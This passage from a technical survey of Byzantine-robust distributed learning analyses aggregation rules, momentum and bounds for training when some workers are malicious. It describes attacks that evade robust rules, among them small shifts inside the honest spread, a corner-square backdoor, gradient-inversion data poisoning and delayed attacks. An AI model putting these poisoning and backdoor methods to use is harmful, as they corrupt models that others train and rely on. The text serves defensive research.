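The first part is the error in A_i, and the second is at most D times the error in B_i. A test of B_i alone could miss a machine that always pushes w away from the optimum, because its errors can sum to zero in B_i but still show up in A_i.

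With high probability, the server never excludes an honest worker. Some liars may pass both tests to the end, but only if the total harm that each of them does is of order DV√T or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess loss after T steps is then at most of order

LD²/T + DV/√(nT) + αDV/√T.

Treating L, D and V as constants, the number of steps needed for an excess loss of ε is about

T ≈ 1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + α²/ε².

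The first term is usually the smallest and would be present even without noise or corrupted gradients. The second is the ordinary effect of noise, which averaging over n workers reduces. The third comes from the workers that send corrupted gradients.

With this method, the error still goes to zero like 1/√T when 1% of the workers lie at every step, whereas an adversary who corrupts 1% of the steps in an ordinary run can leave a permanent error. The method converges only because the other 99% of workers stay honest for the whole run. Chen and colleagues allow the set of lying workers to change from one step to the next, but their guarantee covers a fixed data set and leaves an error that depends on the size of that set.

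### Why adding workers stops helping

The second term of the formula for T shrinks as n grows, but the third does not. If we ignore the first term, which matters only when n is above about 1/ε, a run in which some of the n workers lie takes 1 + α²n times as many steps as a run in which all n are honest. The table shows the number of steps as a percentage of what one honest worker would need.

| Workers | All honest | 10% liars | Ratio |
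|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |

When 10% of workers lie, training with 100 workers takes twice as many steps as it would if all were honest, and training with 10,000 takes about 100 times as many. Going from 100 workers to 10,000 only about halves the time, because adding honest workers averages away noise but not the error from lies if the share of liars stays the same. An operator would do as well with 100 honest workers as with 10,000 of whom a tenth lie.

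Alistarh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the α² term by more than logarithmic factors. They again use the straight-line loss, with a slope of either δ or −δ. Suppose that the noise in each gradient follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that the run has a million steps, and that δ is 0.0001. The average of an honest worker's gradients then follows a bell curve around the true slope with a standard deviation of 0.001. The curves for the two slopes overlap by about 92%. If 10% of the workers lie, they can choose their reports to fill in the parts that do not overlap, so that the reports of all workers together follow the same distribution for both slopes. Even a billion workers would not reveal the sign of the slope, because they would only provide more draws from this distribution. More steps would reveal it, because each honest worker's average would become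 more precise and the two curves would overlap less.

The lying machines can carry out this attack without seeing the honest gradients or reacting to w. They can draw their reports at random from a suitable distribution, and over the whole run each of them looks like a slightly unlucky honest worker.

### When the data set is fixed

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, found the same pattern in a setting where the workers don't draw fresh examples. Each of the n workers stores m examples and computes its gradient from them at every step. For losses that curve upward in every direction, the distance between the final w and the optimum is of order

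trimmed mean: α/√m + 1/√(nm)

coordinate-wise median: α/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m,

leaving out logarithms and the number of parameters. No algorithm can improve on the rate for the trimmed mean. The number of examples per worker now plays the role of the number of steps, and the lies again start to dominate when n is above 1/α².

The extra 1/m appears because the median differs from the mean when the noise is skewed. Averaging over many examples makes each worker's noise more symmetric, so the term is unimportant if every worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers. With 10,000 workers and 100 examples each, the term is ten times the ordinary sampling error. The trimmed mean, however, requires gradients with thinner tails than the median does, and the server must be given an upper limit on the fraction of workers that send false gradients.

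Yin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines. Two machines replaced every label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9, and then computed their gradients correctly. These gradients were of moderate size.

| Aggregation | Liars | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 88.0% |
| Mean | 2 of 40 | 76.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 of 40 | 87.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 2 of 40 | 86.9% |

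The two robust rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the corrupted gradients in this experiment were not designed to avoid detection. Later attacks that were designed to avoid it got past several of these rules.

### Honest workers with different data

Blanchard, Chen, Yin, Alistarh and their colleagues all assume that every honest worker draws examples from the same population, so honest gradients differ only through random noise. In a data centre, the operator can make this assumption roughly true by shuffling the examples before distributing them. It is rarely true in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model on data that never leaves them. An honest phone whose owner writes in a rare language sends unusual gradients, and a rule that discards outliers may discard them.

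A longer history does not solve this problem. When the server adds up gradients over T steps, random differences between two honest workers grow only like √T, but differences caused by their data can grow in proportion to T, just as those caused by a persistent lie do.

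## Attacks that resemble random noise, and momentum as a reply

A robust rule limits the influence of reports that are far from the others. The noisier the honest gradients are, the farther away a report must be to stand out. When the noise is large, an attacker can send a harmful report that is no more unusual than an honest one.

### Room to hide in high dimensions

Suppose a model has d parameters, and the noise in each entry of an honest gradient is independent with standard deviation s. The total variance σ² is then ds². An honest gradient typically lies s√d from the true gradient, and two honest gradients lie about s√(2d) apart. With a million parameters and s = 1, these distances are 1,000 and 1,414.

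A liar can report the true gradient with an error of 1,000 in a single entry. The distance from this report to a typical honest one is √(1,000² + 1,000²), which is also 1,414, so a rule that uses only distances, such as Krum, can't distinguish the liar from an honest worker. An honest worker's error has the same length, but it is spread over a million entries, so no single entry would ever be wrong by 1,000 standard deviations.

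El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out this weakness, which grows like √d. On a loss with many valleys, a large change to one parameter may move training into a bad valley. The gradient still becomes small there, so training converges as the theorems guarantee, but to a useless model. They built an attack that exploits this and tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

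Their remedy, called Bulyan, adds a check on each entry. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2b reports. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4b selected values closest to the median. This second stage removes an error of 1,000 in one entry. However, Bulyan tolerates fewer adversarial workers, at most 24 out of 100, compared with 48 for the original Krum.

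### Small pushes in the same direction

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attack needs no large error in any entry of the gradient. At every step, the adversarial workers shift many entries but keep each within the range of honest values, so each entry looks normal by itself. The gradient as a whole looks normal too, because a shift of s in each of d entries has length s√d, about the same as honest noise with standard deviation s per entry. But the shift is a bias that accumulates over the run, while honest errors largely cancel.

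If all workers draw examples from the same population, attackers can estimate the mean and spread of the honest gradients without seeing them, using data on the machines they control.

Baruch and colleagues first measured how sensitive training is to such shifts. They shifted the reports of *all* workers and used the plain average. (The workers in these experiments sent updated parameters instead of gradients.)

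| Shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The photographs are the harder task, and workers disagree more about them, so a shift of one standard deviation is larger in absolute terms.

In the actual attack on CIFAR-10, 20% of the workers shifted their reports by one standard deviation. The last column below gives accuracies calculated from the reported relative drops and the original accuracy of 59.6%.

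| Aggregation | Relative fall in accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Every robust rule did worse than the plain average. If a fifth of the workers shift their reports by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum uses a single report, so when it selects a corrupt one, the update includes the full shift. Its accuracy of about 20% is close to the 20.9% in the first table, where every worker shifted by the same amount. Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were corrupt. The trimmed mean discards honest values at the extremes but keeps most of the corrupt ones, so the corrupt workers' share of the average rises. In Bulyan, that share can reach nearly half after the selection stage.

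The plain average is still no defence against large false reports.

The same leeway also allows a backdoor. In another experiment, 24% of the workers tried to make the model assign a fixed class to any image with a bright square in one corner, using shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations. On MNIST, this worked for nearly all such images under each of the three robust rules, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked for 81% to 95% of such images, but ordinary accuracy fell by four to eight points, which an operator might notice. The plain average mostly resisted these small shifts, but on MNIST it let the backdoor through every time when the shifts were larger.

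The networks were small, even for 2019, so the exact figures are weak evidence about larger models. But the conference version of *A little is enough* reports similar damage on a third data set, of photographs in 100 classes, where fewer than 25% of the workers could halve the accuracy.

### Why the server has to remember who sent what

A better rule for combining the reports of a single step can't solve this problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, considered every method whose result stays the same if the workers' reports change places at each step. All the medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan belong to this class. For any such method there is a loss, curving upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction, on which the expected excess loss stays at or above the order of

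ασ²/μ,

however long training runs. Here α is again the share of liars. The flatter the loss, the higher this floor, as with the persistent errors in the earlier example of 0.005w².

A case with one parameter and 1,000 workers shows why. Suppose the server might be in either of two situations.

- The loss is w²/2, and 900 honest workers report the exact gradient w. The other 100 workers are liars and report w + 3.33 at every step.
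- Everyone is honest, but the gradients are noisy. At each step, each worker reports w with probability 90% and w + 3.33 with probability 10%. The true gradient is therefore w + 0.33, and the noise has variance 1.

Either way, about 900 reports of w and 100 reports of w + 3.33 arrive at each step. The correct output is w if there are liars and w + 0.33 if there are none. A method that ignores the workers' identities has to treat both cases alike, so it is off by 0.17 or more in at least one of them. More steps don't reduce this error, because each step brings the same mixture of reports.

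When all workers are honest, the number of high reports fluctuates by chance. Adversarial workers have to imitate this fluctuation, and they can if there are enough of them. The theorem assumes at least 4(1 + log T) adversarial workers for a run of T steps, which is about 60 for a million steps.

A record of what each worker sends would soon distinguish the two situations. If there are liars, the same 100 workers send the high value at every step, whereas if all the workers are honest, each sends it about one step in ten.

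Remembering the past without remembering the workers isn't enough. Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule called centred clipping, which starts from the previous step's output v and updates it by

v ← v + average of clip(x_i − v, τ).

Centred clipping resembles the method that Schaipp and colleagues use to estimate a median, applied to many workers at once. It uses information from earlier steps, but it would give the same result if the workers swapped names at each step, so the lower bound still applies. In a test on CIFAR-10, centred clipping without momentum lost accuracy under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, as did the other robust rules.

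The argument also assumes that the same workers send false gradients throughout. If a random tenth of the workers did so at each step, each worker's record would look the same in both situations. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the error floor would then apply to every method, including those that use every past gradient. An attacker might achieve something similar by rejoining under new names, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

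### Momentum at the workers

The simplest useful memory is a running average at each worker. Instead of its latest gradient g_i, worker i sends

m_i ← βm_i + (1 − β)g_i,

where the momentum coefficient β is between 0 and 1. The weights on past gradients sum to 1, but the sum of their squares is only (1 − β)/(1 + β). If the noise at different steps is independent, its standard deviation therefore shrinks by the square root of this number. With β = 0.9, the honest spread becomes 4.4 times smaller, and with β = 0.99 it becomes 14 times smaller.

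Averaging does not shrink a constant push, because the average of identical numbers is the same number. A push of one standard deviation is well hidden among raw gradients, but among averaged gradients, whose standard deviation is smaller, it is 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean with β = 0.9 and 14 with β = 0.99.

Liars can ignore the instruction to average and send whatever they like, but to stay within the honest spread they must now make their push 4.4 or 14 times smaller. A (b, κ)-robust rule has an error of at most √κ times the honest spread, so momentum lowers this bound by the same factor. For the trimmed mean with 10 liars among 100 workers, κ is at most 0.84, so the bound falls from about 0.92 times the honest spread without momentum to about 0.21 or 0.07 times that same spread.

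| Momentum coefficient β | Honest spread | Largest error of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0.92σ |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 0.21σ |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 0.065σ |

When the server uses a robust rule, each worker has to average its gradients over time before the server combines them. If the server instead applies the rule to raw gradients and averages the outputs afterwards, adversarial workers can hide in the full spread of the gradients at every step, and the later average preserves their bias. With a plain average the order makes no difference because both operations are linear, as *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) explains. The paper also proves that momentum at the workers lowers the ratio of variance to gradient length in what the server receives. Krum's original guarantee requires this ratio to be small.

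Momentum averages gradients computed at earlier values of w. A long average is accurate only if w moves slowly, so a high β needs a low learning rate. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lη. With L = 1, a coefficient of 0.99 gives a learning rate of about 0.001.

A fixed momentum coefficient β lowers the error floor, but removing the floor requires β to approach 1 as the run gets longer. In the schedule that Ruan and colleagues analyse, the highest permitted learning rate gives β = 1 − 1/√T for a run of T steps, which is 0.99 for 10,000 steps and 0.999 for a million.

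With such a schedule, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient falls to at most the order of

σ√((1/n + α)/T),

treating L and the starting loss as constants. There is no floor. As in the algorithm of Alistarh and colleagues, adding workers reduces the part with 1/n but not the part with α. With 100 workers, 10% of them liars, the bound is about 3.3 times as large as with none. But the algorithm of Alistarh and colleagues was for convex losses and noise with a fixed maximum size. Momentum works for losses with many valleys and needs only a finite variance. It also never excludes a worker permanently, so a wrong suspicion does less harm.

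The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% adversarial workers, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise these numbers, and the method performed much better in their experiments than the bound suggests. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 using 25 workers, of which 5 were adversarial (11 in one of the four attacks). Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, especially against attacks that resemble random noise. Centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack. They repeated each experiment at least twice, which is enough to show a large effect but not to make fine comparisons between rules.

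### Honest differences that persist

Robust aggregation rules can reject useful gradients even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the previous one. Sixteen workers drew from the same mix of digits, each using one example per step. With a median or Krum, accuracy stuck at 75%, the share of the two most common digits, because the server kept treating gradients from the other eight as outliers. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem.

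Averaging over time should help in such a case, because each worker eventually draws some of the rare digits. It can't help if a few workers hold all the rare digits, because the differences between workers then persist.

Researchers measure this heterogeneity by how far the honest workers' true gradients lie from each other. Let F_i be the loss on the data of worker i and F the average loss over the honest workers. Ruan and colleagues assume that

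average of ‖∇F_i(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ H² + h²‖∇F(w)‖²

at every w. H is an absolute difference, which remains at the optimum if the workers' own optima differ. h is a relative difference, which shrinks along with the gradient. If all workers have the same optimum but some of their losses are steeper than others, H can be zero while h is not.

To see what momentum can do, suppose that σ = 1, H = 0.1 and h = 0.

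| Momentum coefficient β | Honest spread from noise alone | Honest spread with heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

When β is small, noise masks the heterogeneity among honest workers' gradients. At β = 0.999, nearly all the remaining variation comes from this heterogeneity, and adversarial workers can hide in it indefinitely.

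The resulting error floor follows from the earlier bound for absolute and relative errors. If the workers compute exact gradients, the squared error of a robust rule is at most κH² + κh²‖∇F(w)‖². Putting this into the bound gives

(1 − κh²) × average of ‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + κH².

So κh² corresponds to r², the squared size of a relative error. If κh² is below 1, training reaches a floor of κH²/(1 − κh²).

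With mini-batches there is noise as well. Ruan and colleagues proved that the floor for the squared gradient is then of the following order:

without momentum: (κσ² + κH²)/(1 − κh²)

with momentum at the workers: κH²/(1 − κh²).

Momentum removes the part of the floor due to noise and leaves the part due to heterogeneity, so how much it helps depends on which is larger. With κ = 0.84 and h = 0 again, and constant factors ignored, momentum reduces the floor from about 85 to 0.84 if σ = 10 and H = 1, but by only 1% if σ = 1 and H = 10.

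### When the guarantee fails altogether

The guarantee no longer holds if κh² is 1 or more, as with any relative error with r of at least 1. For the trimmed mean with κ = 0.84, this happens once h² reaches about 1.2. At h² = 1 the guarantee still holds, but the floor is more than six times as high as at h = 0.

A better rule has a lower κ, but no rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). Even at that value, κh² < 1 holds only if the share of liars is below 1/(2 + h²).

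| Relative difference h² | Largest share of liars |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 8 | 10% |

This limit applies to any deterministic method and isn't just a weakness of the proof. Ruan and colleagues cite a lower bound, proved in 2023 by Youssef Allouah and colleagues, that grows to infinity as the share of adversarial workers approaches 1/(2 + h²). Robust training can therefore tolerate any minority of adversarial workers, as is often claimed, only when the workers' data are similar enough.

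The proof for momentum requires a much stricter condition, κh² < 1/56. If 10 of 100 workers are adversarial, h² must then be below 0.14 even with the lowest possible κ. Ruan and colleagues say that other parameter choices relax the limit on κh² to 1/28 when the learning rate is constant. The true limit is probably higher still, since the lower bounds give no reason to think that momentum makes training more fragile.

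### How tight are the bounds?

Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so their formulas for the two floors are tight up to constant factors. The proof is simple if h = 0. Suppose two honest workers have gradients w + H and w − H, whose mean is w, and the server computes this mean and subtracts √κH. This rule satisfies the definition of (b, κ)-robustness, but training settles at w = √κH, where the squared gradient is κH². Momentum does not change this result, because the two workers' gradients always differ by 2H.

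The damage in this construction comes from a rule designed to be as bad as κ permits, not from liars. The construction proves that nobody can derive a better guarantee from κ alone, but not that the trimmed mean or Krum would do this badly against real liars. The 2023 lower bound does concern real liars, but when h = 0 it contains b/(n − 2b) in place of κ. For the trimmed mean with 10 liars among 100 workers, b/(n − 2b) is 0.125 and κ is 0.84, which leaves almost a sevenfold gap between the damage liars can certainly do and the limit the proof guarantees.

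Ruan and colleagues separated the two sources of error more directly in their experiments. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, all honest at first, using four robust rules (the averaging version of Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median). They varied the noise by changing the mini-batch size, and the heterogeneity by changing the mix of digits on each worker. For comparison, they trained with momentum and the plain average of the honest workers.

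| Data on the workers | Mini-batch | Result without momentum | Result with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 64 | Clearly below the plain average | About the same as without momentum |
| Similar | 1 | Much worse than the plain average | Close to the plain average |

This agrees with the theory. They then gave the workers very different data, used mini-batches of one, and made 4 of the 17 workers adversarial. Momentum helped under all three attacks, including a version of the attack of Baruch and colleagues, but the results still fell short of the honest average. The pattern was the same for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. They tuned the learning rate for each method and reported its best result, so an operator who can't tune against a known attack may do worse.

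Protecting against liars unavoidably loses some accuracy, even when nobody attacks. In the earlier example with 90 reports of 0 and 10 reports of 1, a rule that protects against 10 liars has to return 0. If everyone is honest, the right answer is 0.1, and the squared error is a ninth of the variance of the reports. According to a 2025 result that Ruan and colleagues cite, in an honest run any rule that protects against b liars can have a squared error of at least b/(n − b) times the variance.

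### Less smooth losses

The analysis so far assumes a fixed smoothness constant L, but some losses have none. For example, the slope of w⁴ changes ever faster as w grows. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with L₀ plus L₁ times the length of the gradient, so the loss may bend more sharply where it is steep. The workers use momentum, and the server applies a robust rule and takes a normalised step, which limits how far w moves in one step even where the loss is steep.

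Under this weaker assumption, the smallest expected gradient length during the run falls toward a floor of 4κH at a rate of T^(−1/4), the same rate as for ordinary SGD on losses with many valleys. Here κ refers to plain distances instead of squared ones, so its values differ from those above. The result assumes h = 0, and the floor disappears only if H is also zero.

Bolatov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 3 malicious workers out of 20, and with the digits sorted so that each worker had only a few of the ten. They also tested it on a small language model that predicts one character at a time. Overall, it was more robust to attacks than momentum without normalisation. The experiments used a fixed momentum coefficient of 0.9 and a different learning-rate schedule from the theorem, so they are better evidence for the method than for the theorem's exact convergence rate.

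### A claim of exact convergence

If heterogeneity always leaves an error floor, a method that converges exactly despite adversarial machines must rely on an assumption that the lower bounds do not include. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) claim exact convergence in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* for networks without a central server, where each machine exchanges parameters with its neighbours. Their method first trains for a while with an existing robust algorithm, then tries to identify the adversarial machines, cuts the links from them, and continues with ordinary averaging.

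In the identification step, each machine computes two gradients from separate halves of a reserved data set. A neighbour measures how each gradient deviates from a robust average and takes the inner product of the two deviations. For an honest machine, both deviations are independent noise, so the product is about as likely to be negative as positive. For a machine with different data, both deviations contain the same difference, so the product tends to be large and positive. The number of strongly negative products gives an estimate of how many honest machines have a strongly positive product by chance, and each machine uses this estimate to set its cutoff for the product.

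With high probability, the squared gradient then falls to zero at a rate of order 1/√(mT), where m is the number of honest machines. Ordinary decentralised training without any bad machines converges at the same rate.

The result does not contradict the lower bounds, because its assumptions exclude the cases behind them. All honest machines draw their data from a single distribution, so they differ only through their finite samples. With a central server, momentum already removes the floor in that case if the honest losses are identical. The bad machines draw their data from other distributions, and this must shift their gradients by a large amount compared with the noise. That rules out the attackers of Alistarh and colleagues, which look like slightly unlucky honest workers. The assumptions also rule out honest machines with unusual data, which this test would probably cut off.

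Another limitation is that the machines carry out the identification only once, before the main part of training, so a machine that behaves honestly until then and attacks afterwards would go undetected. The theory excludes this case by assuming that every bad machine has a fixed distribution of bad data, but a real attacker could wait. In one of the attacks in the experiments of Bolatov and colleagues, the bad machines behave honestly for the first 50 steps and then send the honest machines' average, reversed and doubled.

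## Poisoned data compared with arbitrary gradients from 2022 onwards

A Byzantine worker can send any vector as its gradient. Far more people can contribute training examples than can control a worker, for instance by posting text online or marking emails as spam, but the training program computes the gradients of those examples correctly. Intuitively, these people should be able to do less harm than someone who controls a worker. Since 2022, several groups have studied how much less, and the answer depends on the kind of harm.

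### The gradients that examples can produce

A poisoned example can only produce a gradient that the loss function yields for some input and label. Suppose a model predicts wx from an input x, and the label is y. With half-squared error, the gradient is (wx − y)x, so if labels can be any number, a single example can produce any gradient. A yes-or-no classifier with the usual logistic loss instead has the gradient (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 or 0, so the gradient is never longer than the input. If the program rejects inputs longer than 10, no example can produce a gradient longer than 10.

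This limit affects how many examples an attacker must poison. The attacker can hold w at a chosen target only if the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones there. If the average clean gradient at the target has length 1 and 1% of the examples are poisoned, the average poisoned gradient must have length 99. If the maximum length is 10, the attacker must poison at least one example in eleven. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a threshold, computable without training, that largely determines which targets an attacker can reach with a given share of poisoned data.

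In a neural network, the direction of the gradient is also limited. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, whereas even a small network for classifying it may have more than a million parameters. Changing one photograph can therefore produce only a small fraction of all possible gradients.

An ordinary poisoner also has to finish before training starts, so they can't react to w. But poisoning is harder to detect, because a user who poisons data can hand over the whole data set and prove that every gradient was computed correctly from it.

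### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one setting these limits do not affect where training can end up.

The setting is personalised federated learning. Each user i has a local model v_i, and a server maintains a global model w. Training minimises the sum of all users' losses on their own data plus a penalty λ‖w − v_i‖² for each user, which pulls the local models and the global model together. Each user reports the gradient of this penalty with respect to w, which is 2λ(w − v_i), and the server uses the sum of these gradients to take a gradient step on w.

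Now let one user be an attacker with a target for w. The theorem states that a gradient attack can bring w to the target if and only if some data set can bring w as close to the target as the attacker wants. It assumes that

- every user's loss is convex and the learning rate is constant
- the gradients in the attack converge to a fixed vector
- a user who supplies enough examples labelled by some model will end up with a local model as close to it as desired, whatever the other users supply.

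Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression have the last property. A designer would want this property, since it means that honest users with plenty of data get the model they prefer.

The proof converts the attacker's gradient into a local model, then converts that model into data. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and an attacker wants the global model w to be 1. At w = 1 each honest user sends a gradient of 2λ, for a total of 20λ, so a gradient attacker would send −20λ. To send the same gradient while following the protocol, the attacker needs a local model v with 2λ(1 − v) = −20λ, which gives v = 11. The attacker therefore labels many examples with a model of 11 and then follows the protocol. The global model settles at the average of ten zeros and one 11, which is 1.

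The theorem doesn't limit how much poisoned data the attacker can use. For linear regression one example is enough, but with N users its input must grow like N and its label like N², so a simple check would catch it. The attacker can avoid this by supplying on the order of N² examples with inputs of ordinary size.

In an experiment by Farhadkhani and colleagues on handwritten digits, the attacker wanted a model that classifies every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Ten honest users had 6,000 examples each. A gradient attack succeeded, and so did a poisoned data set of only 2,000 images. The researchers made these images from random ones, not from pictures of digits. They moved them close to the point where the attacker's model assigns all ten labels equal probability, because labels there give the most information about the model.

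Penalizing the distance λ‖w − v_i‖ instead of its square stops the gradient attack, because each user's penalty then contributes a gradient of norm at most λ to the update of w. In the example, w stays at 0 with ten honest users and one attacker, much as it would with a geometric median. Data poisoning and gradient attacks are still equivalent, but both are now weak.

The theorem also extends impossibility results from arbitrary gradients to poisoned data. If 10 of 100 users poison their data, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average will be less than one ninth of the largest disagreement between honest users.

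The theorem does not cover deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, so even a large data set would not determine a single model. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory still applies if only the last layer is trained, provided the attacker can construct inputs with any desired internal representation.

### Robust rules and the same order of error

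The server in the equivalence theorem simply adds up the reports. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues let the server use any defence and asked whether protection against arbitrary gradients is excessive for a system that faces only poisoned data.

In terms of the excess loss, it is not. For smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

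(b/n) × H²/μ

when b of n workers have poisoned data. The trimmed mean with momentum at the workers reaches this order even when the b workers send arbitrary vectors, as long as b stays clearly below half.

The earlier example of 90 reports of 0 and 10 reports of 1 illustrates the lower bound. Ten workers whose training examples all have the value 1 send those 10 reports by following the protocol, so nobody has to forge a gradient.

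The bounds on the number of steps agree less closely. The bound for arbitrary gradients has an extra factor of L/μ in its noise term, so the two bounds can differ a hundredfold when the loss curves 100 times as much in its most curved direction as in its least curved. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the larger bound is correct for both poisoned data and arbitrary gradients.

They also found that the floor depends on how an attacker distributes bad examples. If 10% of the workers have entirely poisoned data, the floor is of order 0.1 × H²/μ. If 10% of the examples on every worker are poisoned, it is of order 0.1 × σ²/μ, where σ² is now the variance among the examples on a single worker. When data varies much more between workers than within each one, poisoning all the data on a few workers does more damage.

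### Turning malicious gradients into images

For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) gave a gradient attacker and a data poisoner the same opportunities, except that the poisoner had to send an image instead of a gradient.

They trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). At every step the attacker computed a malicious gradient. One kind reversed the average gradient, another made the average perpendicular to the honest gradient, and a third was a version of the small persistent push of Baruch and colleagues. The gradient attacker sent this vector directly, while the poisoner adjusted the pixels of images step by step, within the permitted range, to bring their correctly computed gradient as close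 to it as possible. This technique, gradient inversion, comes from privacy research, where it reconstructs private training examples from their gradients. A matching image certainly exists there because a real example produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may have no matching image.

When 1% of the gradients were false, plain averaging kept accuracy at about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. This happened with all three attacks and with both SGD and Adam.

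The poisoned images were less reliable. At 1% of each mini-batch, the first two attacks at most slowed SGD down a little. The third made three of four runs diverge. Against Adam, no attack on this network destroyed the model, although the third one delayed training:

| Share of poisoned images | Best validation accuracy with Adam | Epoch in which Adam reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% | 4 |
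| 1% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 10% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 62.1% | 22 |

Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference to the way Adam rescales the gradients, which prevents sudden divergence. That can't be the whole explanation, because false gradients easily disrupted training with Adam. Adam seems to be safe here only when combined with the limits on the gradients a poisoned image can produce. The first two attacks did work on a small vision transformer, also trained with Adam, but only at higher shares of poisoned images.

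Robust aggregation gave partial protection. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) recommends removing outlying gradients as a general defence against poisoning, because poisoned examples often have much larger gradients than clean ones. The images designed to reverse the gradient fit this pattern, and MultiKrum rejected nearly all of them when they made up 5% of the mini-batch. But it accepted about 91% of the images designed to imitate the small push, and accuracy fell sharply even though MultiKrum was set to withstand 10% bad gradients.

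The attacker in these experiments knows the current value of every parameter, the update rule and the aggregation rule, and has clean data from the same source as the training set. Above all, it can compute new images for the current w and insert them into every mini-batch. Someone who plants pictures on a website can do none of this, and Bouaziz and colleagues call the threat model impractical for now. Keeping the best version of the model from earlier in the run also limited the damage, and the attack was weaker when the images had to stay close to real photographs.

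Attacks that prepare the poisoned data only once have been much less effective. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, such attacks had only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks, apart from one that needed at least 80% poisoned data and was still less severe than a gradient attack. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* likewise describes the effect of poisoning a small share of the data on overall accuracy as "underwhelming". The experiments therefore show that gradients computed correctly from poisoned data can ruin a neural network, but most of the attacker's power came from the ability to react at every step.

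### Where arbitrary gradients do more harm

The 2024 results concern how well training minimises the loss when workers keep drawing fresh examples. In practice, workers usually have a fixed set of examples, and a model can fit these well but do badly on new ones. The generalisation error is the loss on new examples minus the loss on the training examples.

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved that arbitrary gradients can make the generalisation error larger than any poisoned data can. They measure stability, which is the most that the trained model's loss on any input can change when one honest worker replaces one training example. The expected generalisation error is never larger than this change.

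Their server uses a rule that selects the n − b gradients that agree best with each other (those with the smallest variance in their most variable direction) and averages them. This rule is among the best known for minimising the training loss. Suppose each worker has m examples, the loss is convex, and no honest gradient is longer than G. After T steps, the change in the loss is at most

all workers honest, plain average: 2ηG²T × 1/(nm)

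b workers with poisoned data: 2ηG²T × (b/(n − b) + 1/((n − b)m)).

With 100 workers holding 1,000 examples each, the factor after the multiplication sign is 0.00001 in the first case and about 0.11, or 11,000 times as large, when 10 workers are poisoned.

The increase is so large because one example can change which workers the rule selects. Suppose there are three workers, one of them poisoned, and the loss is linear, so the gradients stay constant during training. The workers report 0, −1 and 0.99. The rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets 0.495. If the first worker replaces one of its 100 examples, its report can fall from 0 to −0.01. The closest pair is then −0.01 and −1, which average −0.505, so the two runs move in opposite directions from the first step onwards. A plain average would have changed by only 0.003. Boudou and colleagues used this kind of example to show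 that the bound for poisoning is tight up to a constant.

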